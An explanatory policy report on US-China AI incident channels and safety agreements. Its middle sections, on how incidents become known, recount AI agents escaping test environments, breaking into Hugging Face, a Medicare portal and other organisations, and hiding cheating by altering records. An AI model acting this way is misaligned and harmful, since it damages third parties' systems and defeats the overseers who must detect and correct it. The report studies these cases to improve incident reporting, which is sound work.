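# Verifying AI agreements between rival states: incident reporting compared with binding safety treaties

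## What warning channels, treaties and pauses are, and what has been agreed

States that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) can promise to warn each other when something goes wrong with an AI system. They can also promise to keep the models they build below some limit, or to stop building them for a time. Most of the companies that train frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their day, are American or Chinese. In September 2026 the governments of the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents, but they have not agreed to any limit on what either may build.

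Most of the vocabulary comes from arms control. A *confidence-building measure* is a step that reduces misunderstanding between states without limiting what they build, such as a hotline, advance notice of a missile test, or an exchange of data on troop numbers. The American and Chinese militaries already have one for ships and aircraft. Their officers meet every year to review how both sides have followed written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, most recently in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An *incident channel* is a confidence-building measure too, an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. A *pause* is an agreed halt to training or deploying AI models above a stated threshold. It burdens a state even when nothing goes wrong, which a hotline hardly does.

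### Legal force

Those terms describe what a state promises, while "treaty" and "political commitment" describe how far the promise legally binds it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the rules for making and ending treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title.

A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, so a "memorandum of understanding" may or may not be one. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were binding on both countries, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement. In 1974 the same court ruled that France had bound itself, without an agreement with any other state, by announcing publicly that it would end its nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In both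 cases the judges considered the words and the circumstances in which officials had used them.

If a state breaches a binding commitment, the other parties have a legal claim against it. They can demand that it comply and repair the damage, and after a serious breach of a treaty they may suspend their own obligations under it. Breaching a political commitment gives them no legal claim, so they can only do what they could have done anyway, such as protest, walk out of talks or withdraw favours. Governments often prefer political commitments for this reason, and because they are quicker to make. A US president needs no domestic approval for a joint statement, but needs two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty in the constitutional sense. Presidents also conclude other binding agreements without that vote.

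### Three separate questions

Three questions about any warning line or pause need separate answers: what a state must do, whether anyone can check that it does so, and what follows if it does not. Describing warning lines as soft and political, and pauses as hard and legal, confuses these questions.

A duty to notify can be legally binding even though it requires states only to share information, while a pause may rest on promises alone. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states concluded a convention that legally obliges them to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that may spread dangerous radiation across borders. Both the United States and China are parties. By contrast, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 on the basis of public announcements, without a treaty. The Soviet Union therefore broke no treaty when it resumed testing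 in September 1961.

Whether an agreement provides for verification also does not depend on whether it is legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a binding ban but has no inspectorate. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states of Europe and North America agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. The document is expressly a political commitment, yet it gave each state the right to send inspectors onto the others' territory.

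Even if an AI agreement were a binding treaty, a state that broke it could still face no consequences. The nuclear accident convention provides for arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice, but lets any party opt out of both when it joins. A state that suspects another of making biological weapons may complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

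### From Geneva to the summit of September 2026

The US-China record on AI begins in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House wrote of a shared need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks", while the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI, along with counter-narcotics, among subjects for cooperation through existing or new channels.

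Chinese and U.S. officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The agenda covered the risks of AI, global governance and issues of mutual concern (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). Both sides called the talks "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*, China Daily), but the governments issued no joint statement.

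The nearest thing to a substantive promise came that November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, where Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentioned this pledge two years later, when a broader one was in the news. The pledge is a one-sentence political commitment with no procedure for checking it. Even so, getting both sides to put the same idea in writing again has proved harder than one might expect.

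The official dialogue then lapsed. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay first published in Foreign Policy, Xiao (2026) counted two years without a formal meeting on AI. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

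The dialogue took shape inside trade negotiations. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for the eighth round of their economic talks. China's commerce ministry announced afterwards, in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, that the two men had held a "first" dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. (It was the first in that setting. Geneva had also been a first.)

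Bessent proposed a notification mechanism for incidents involving national security. He presented it as a way for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent, according to Deschide.md's *SUA şi China vor deschide un ”canal de comunicare” dedicat incidentelor AI*. By 21 September he had told CNBC that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line" and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

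### Two texts of one agreement

Before the summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too. Xi told him at the White House that AI development must always stay under human control. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports both remarks.

The US and China published the results separately. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes its AI passage in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 26 September the Chinese government released a list of eight outcomes, with AI seventh, which CCTV News printed in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

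| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese eight-point text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
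| Meaning of "incident", threshold for a report | Absent | Absent |
| Office in charge | Absent | Absent |
| Duty to report or to answer | Absent | Absent |

The difference in names drew headlines. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text keeps the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, as does the English version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). When asked about this, China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* interpreted as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account. In technical writing, "superintelligence" (SI) means a system far beyond human ability, so an official who read the term literally could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" doesn't cover an accident with a less capable model. But the administration uses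 SI as a new name for AI, so the difference is probably only one of wording.

More importantly, both texts appear from their AI passages to be political commitments. Each government issued its own version, and the passages contain nothing about signature, ratification or entry into force. The governments also promised less than the word "hotline" suggests. They agreed to set up a line that could carry warnings, but neither promised to warn the other of anything.

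The two armed forces went a step further at the same summit, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group of defence officials met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. A memorandum need not be legally binding, but both sides would at least sign the same text.

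### What the channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, on the day of the announcement, that nobody could tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give.

The trigger has changed each time it was described. Bessent's proposal in September covered incidents that touch national security, the summit texts refer to incidents with no qualifier, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". If a model broke out of its test environment at a private laboratory and copied itself to a rented server, and an engineer deleted the copy within the hour, that would be an incident under the summit texts. Whether it was serious would be open to argument, and it would touch national security only if an official decided that it did. A government that did not want to report it could choose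 a definition afterwards that excluded it.

Ifeng described the line as one for *anquan* incidents, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. An American official who hears "security" may think of a hostile cyberattack, while a Chinese counterpart may equally have in mind a model that fails with no attacker involved. Governments will want to handle the two very differently, because a warning about an attack comes close to an accusation, whereas a government that reports its own model's failure is admitting a fault.

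Bessent and He, who lead the trade talks, are the only people publicly linked to the arrangement. Trade officials can negotiate a channel, but running one requires people on duty at all hours with technical support, and neither government has named an office for it. Because the AI talks are tied to trade, a dispute over tariffs or chips could stall them along with the rest of the agenda. Neither text obliges the recipient of a warning to acknowledge it, answer questions about it or pass it on to its own companies.

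Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. In his prepared remarks, he said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and he repeated that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the same position as in September, almost seven weeks earlier. The purpose was to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while the competition continued, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to another news account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

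### Shenzhen as a worked example

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He called this an important outcome. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks.

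In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) carried from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, though the general phrase could cover them. Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, before anyone had reported a military understanding, so they are weak evidence that he agreed to something new in Shenzhen.

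Bessent gave two answers in one interview about what this understanding requires a state to do. His phrase "any military decisions" would include routing supplies and sorting drone footage. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reported that he also said AI should not independently authorise major military operations, a much smaller category. Centrum.cz asked whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

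Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. The promise of human control would then change little, because humans would be involved in every decision but would mostly follow the machine.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and it is hard to see how an outsider could. Satellite images would not show whether an officer weighed a recommendation or merely clicked through it. Neither government has stated any consequences for a breach. International law recognises some spoken agreements, so the lack of a written text does not by itself settle whether this one is binding. But one side has described the agreement on television and the other has not confirmed it, so a claim of breach would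 fail at the first step, showing what the parties had agreed.

The Lima pledge is no easier to verify, but it concerns a single decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments also put it in writing, so either can at least quote the other's words back.

### After Shenzhen

Both September texts put the next round of the AI dialogue in or by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and described preparations within the trade mechanism. No other outlet is known to have confirmed that date, and neither government is known to have announced that the round took place.

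In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the notification mechanism was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held their expected follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Relations had not eased either. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

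The prospects for restraint are even worse. VOA reported that Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. The Free Press Journal reported that senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls for a slower pace from the heads of the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount."

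Warnings were much better received at the same event. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, and incident reporting to be mandatory. For the channel between China and the United States, he proposed that the two governments align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents must be reported.

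## How an AI incident becomes known to a developer and its government

Gong's proposal assumes that each government knows about the AI accidents in its own country, but in 2026 governments often did not. Before one government can warn another, the developer has to notice that a model has done something unintended, someone has to identify the model responsible, the developer has to tell an official, and the official has to judge how serious the incident is. In the best-documented cases of 2026, most of the delay came before the developer told any official.

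### Four incidents

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on agents, which are AI systems that can act on a computer with little supervision. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, the first in April. The fourth case involved Google's Gemini model in May, and Google confirmed it in September.

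| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the start | By 16 July from the victim; by 21 July from OpenAI | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August, up to 55 days later | 10 September, 84 days after the event | 24 September, 98 days after the event |
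| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest | None mentioned by Anthropic | 30 July |
| Gemini (Google) | May | Not established | Not established | September |

Sources differ on the date of the Australian breach. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 July. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents his government later tabled in parliament date it to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States.

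Most of the discovery dates come only from the companies themselves. The main outside check is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a scientist from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They studied how the agents behaved and reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research (2026), which also published it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents a week after that period ended, so the investigation does little to confirm when the company knew or whom it told.

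### Noticing

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before Hugging Face suffered any damage. The company wrote in its 26 August technical report that an internal team had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Another alert on 5 July led responders to a serious compromise of an internal software service, which they took offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began four days later.

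Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded, with hindsight, that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It said the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating with each other, or what that meant.

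The date of "discovery" is therefore ambiguous. OpenAI knew on 5 July that its agents had compromised its own systems, on 19 July that something was wrong again, and on 20 July that an outside company had been harmed. A rule that gives a developer a set number of days from discovery must specify which of these dates counts, since a company under pressure will naturally choose the last.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found its three breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a search prompted by OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. The review began on 23 July, found suspicious records that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. They had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's records for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either.

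OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in much the same way, through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. So the number of incidents the public knows about depends heavily on how many old records developers have searched. A company may have no known incidents only because it has never searched its records.

### Tracing an attack to a model

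Hugging Face quickly worked out that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but could not tell whose it was. On 16 July it publicly described the attack without naming a source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, since Hugging Face knew about the damage and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved.

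Reuters' sources described a similar sequence in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), saying OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after the victim had gone public. In the same article, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

This match was easy because the two companies were used to dealing with each other and had good reason to cooperate. If the victim had been a company in Hangzhou, it might have had nobody at OpenAI to call, and might have suspected a hostile government of the attack. The developer's government would have had nothing to report before 20 July, because the developer didn't know until then that its agents had attacked anyone.

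### Telling a government

In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to notify the government. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, and a source told Reuters that the company had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the hack. At that point, law enforcement could have learned only that an unidentified AI agent had broken into a company.

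OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its 21 July announcement, according to one unnamed person in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). If so, the administration learned of OpenAI's role within about a day of OpenAI working it out. Two days after the announcement, a White House official confirmed in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. The announcement itself (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention notifying any government.

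Congress had less information. On 31 July the chairman and the senior opposition member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a briefing. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, bases its account of the incident on the company's public statements and on news reports.

In Australia, OpenAI did send a notice, but it took a long time to reach anyone senior. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. The agency's security team opened the message the following afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the minister's explanation that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The team began testing the claim on Monday 14 September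 and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The agency then told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Albanese complained about the choice of mailbox as well as the delay. He said Altman admitted that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI took another four weeks to send the email after recording the breach internally, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have offered the briefing and supporting evidence mentioned in its email in August, with a warning that its inquiry was unfinished.

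OpenAI wrote directly to the agency whose system its agent had entered. A communication line between the US and Australian governments could have carried the warning earlier only if OpenAI had also told the US government. Anthropic told its testing partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, but its post doesn't mention telling a government.

### Judging how grave it is

Officials who receive a report still have to decide what it means. Australian ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

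The Medicare breach was minor when measured by damage, the usual standard. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had touched patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", but he was worried because nobody had asked the agent to get around the barrier. An official would have escalated the incident immediately if grading it by what it revealed about control over AI systems, but not if grading it by harm. The US-China channel has no published rule on which standard to use.

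An outsider needs extensive access to judge the second kind of gravity. According to The Decoder's summary of METR's list, independent investigators need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete records and interview staff. They would also want to search the training data for earlier cases of the same conduct. METR suggested that narrower initial inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Few governments could carry out a full investigation at short notice, so in the first days an official is likely to depend on the developer's own view of how serious its failure was.

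### Which events count

All of this assumes that someone at the developer recognises an event as an incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only in September, after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees had known for weeks and said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

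Whatever the motives behind it, the explanation reveals a gap in rules that cover security breaches. A company with such rules will ask whether anyone stole data or damaged a system. If agents only post messages on somebody else's abandoned website, the answer may be no, even though they have again acted outside their instructions and on somebody else's property.

OpenAI tried to fill this gap on 16 September with a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or safety limits a developer has set. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives a timetable of six business days for cases that are ready to publish, twelve for those that need a little more work, and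 no fixed limit for complex ones. The complex cases include those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, which are the ones a foreign government would most want to hear about quickly.

OpenAI published six reports along with the scheme. None concerned the Medicare breach, although the company had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware attributed the omission to the slow track. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI also said it was working on ways to report such incidents to the US government, so it had no settled procedure for this as of mid-September.

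The US government had not settled the question either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or specifying who should investigate one. The White House had drawn up a framework for advanced models before their release, but it contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, and officials would not let the companies photograph or scan the final text. According to one source, the framework's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one.

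*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that under existing state laws, a developer can't tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether a model deceived it and whether the incident points to a catastrophe, but finding that out is the purpose of a report. The paper proposes that developers report whatever is most likely to change a government's view of the risk, such as an unexpected result, a sign of dangerous capability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard.

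One objection is that a duty to report every unexpected shortcut would overwhelm the recipients, since OpenAI's technical report describes cheating on tests as a problem in all current frontier models. Arnold and Llerena answer that most reports could be brief, periodic and grouped together, with rapid notice only for the worst events. That would help, but under the standard "likely to change a government's view", the developer would still have to guess what the government thinks.

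A narrower test would be whether a model entered or altered someone else's computer system without permission. It would have covered Hugging Face, Medicare, Anthropic's three cases and very probably the wiki, and no one would have had to prove deception or estimate a future catastrophe. But it would have missed what OpenAI saw on 5 July, when the damage was still inside the company and a warning would have been most useful.

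### The laws that could feed a warning line

A government can avoid depending on developers' goodwill by legally requiring them to report incidents. Four sets of rules come closest to such a requirement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets the deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has no equivalent rule for frontier models, but it requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents.

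| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": three kinds involve actual harm, one involves a model that deceives its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
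| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act with code of practice | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; under the code 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
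| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Harm to a network or its data above set levels, such as a leak affecting a million people | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law, up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases | In force since 1 November 2025 |

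California's law would probably not have required a report in any of the four cases. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face, Medicare or Anthropic cases, which rules out the three categories that depend on harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face case in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They were unsure partly because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

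OpenAI's August report partly removes that doubt. The company found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the evaluator, and that their written reasoning was explicit about this. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it looked in July. OpenAI could still dispute that the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no way to measure that.

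The Medicare agent got around an Australian website's defences, which is not deception against OpenAI. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that the company and its partner had left open by mistake, so they subverted no control. Whether the Gemini case meets the definition depends on facts that have not been established. New York uses the same definition, so the results would have been the same even if its law had been in force. Illinois's SB 315 also copies the definition.

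Europe's rule had the best chance of requiring a report. The code of practice counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and gives a company five days to report after it learns that its model was involved. Reports would have been due by 25 July for the Hugging Face attack and by 29 July for Anthropic's breaches, a day before Anthropic went public. Both developers could have argued that the rule didn't apply. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a released product. The Medicare incident looks too mild to qualify as serious harm.

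China's measures apply to networks in China, so none of the four incidents, as publicly described, would have fallen under them. If the same incidents had happened there, the duty to report would have fallen mainly on the victim, as the operator of the damaged network, and the victim might not have known that an AI agent was responsible. The developer would have had to report damage to its own systems, such as OpenAI suffered in early July, but only if the damage passed the thresholds for lost money or leaked data. A leak of aggregate figures from a statistics portal would most likely fall below those thresholds.

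These reporting deadlines start only once somebody has found an incident, so they don't shorten the longest delay, which is the time before discovery. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI recorded by 12 August, the company would have had until 27 August to report it, 70 days after the event. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut that to 58 days, and a four-hour limit like China's to 55. To get below that, a law would have to make developers search their records promptly.

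It also matters who receives the report, because the federal government would operate any line of communication with Beijing. California's emergency office may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but the law does not require it to. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies submit about their internal use of AI models. No federal rule provides the federal government with the same information.

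### Disclosures by Chinese developers

Few public reports of this kind come from Chinese companies. The Indian Express names Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI as companies that disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, and only Moonshot, based in Beijing, is Chinese.

The lack of disclosures from Chinese developers is very weak evidence about how often their models misbehave. The American disclosures came in a cluster, after one victim went public and developers began to search old records. Anthropic had disclosed no such incidents before 23 July, although its logs already contained three breaches. A Chinese developer that has not run a comparable search would be silent whether or not it had a problem, and so would one that ran the search and kept the results to itself.

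The scarcity of published Chinese cases does not prove concealment either, because Chinese developers may run fewer tests in which agents have the tools and time to escape, or may watch them more closely. Moonshot's disclosure shows at least that a Chinese company can publish such a case.

Under China's measures, reports go to the authorities and need not be published, so the Cyberspace Administration may hold accounts of AI incidents that no outsider has seen. An American official who hears nothing over the new line cannot tell whether no incident occurred, the developer missed one, or the Chinese government has a report and has decided not to pass it on.

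## How warnings pass between rival governments

Suppose the Chinese government has a report of an AI accident that has reached computers in the United States. An official in Beijing has to decide to warn Washington and then write the warning. The warning has to reach someone in Washington with the authority to act, who must work out what it means and answer. Rival governments have built communication lines for such messages since 1963, and equipment was seldom the reason those lines failed.

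### From the decision to the reply

Officials usually have reasons not to send a warning, since doing so means admitting a fault and may show a rival where their country's systems are weak. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control attaché in Beijing, defended AI talks partly on the grounds that they help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). A Chinese official who read that would have a good argument against sending a warning.

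Some incidents would also embarrass the government that reported them. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it did not know of the matter. If the account is right, the United States could not have warned China about this failure without revealing that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an invented report.

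Even an official willing to pass on a warning may need other offices to agree. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that in China, several ministries and the Cyberspace Administration share the supervision of AI. In Washington, a new "Super Intelligence Force" is working out how companies should report incidents to the government, but it has no regulatory powers.

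A warning can be too vague to use. A message such as "We have had a serious AI incident" would alarm the recipient without giving them anything to act on. A precise warning can also fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks ahead, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster.

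A recipient with the right authority still has to interpret the warning. Lawfare gives the example of an American military drone that malfunctions in the South China Sea, where the United States might want to warn the Chinese armed forces. A Chinese commander could reasonably take the warning at face value or see it as a cover story for a drone sent to test his defences, a threat ("we cannot say what it will do next"), or an admission that the United States had attacked and now regretted it. Hotlines can carry propaganda and deception and may make a crisis worse, according to an analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2020).

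The last step is the recipient's reply. An acknowledgement confirms that the message arrived, and questions show the sender what the recipient has understood. Without a reply, the sender cannot know whether the other side is investigating, preparing to retaliate or unaware of the warning. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in November 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly what should happen after an AI alert.

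### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a crucial letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave both sides time to think and left a record. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless passages of text, so they would soon notice a breakdown.

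The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the line that the planes had been sent to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet vessels following the American fleet could watch where the planes went. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped fighting. A recipient therefore couldn't assume that a message sent over the line was meant to ease the crisis.

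Before the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. The agreement banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and gave captains a code of signals to announce their manoeuvres. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met each year to review the incidents. These reviews continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. American naval officials credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters, but in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

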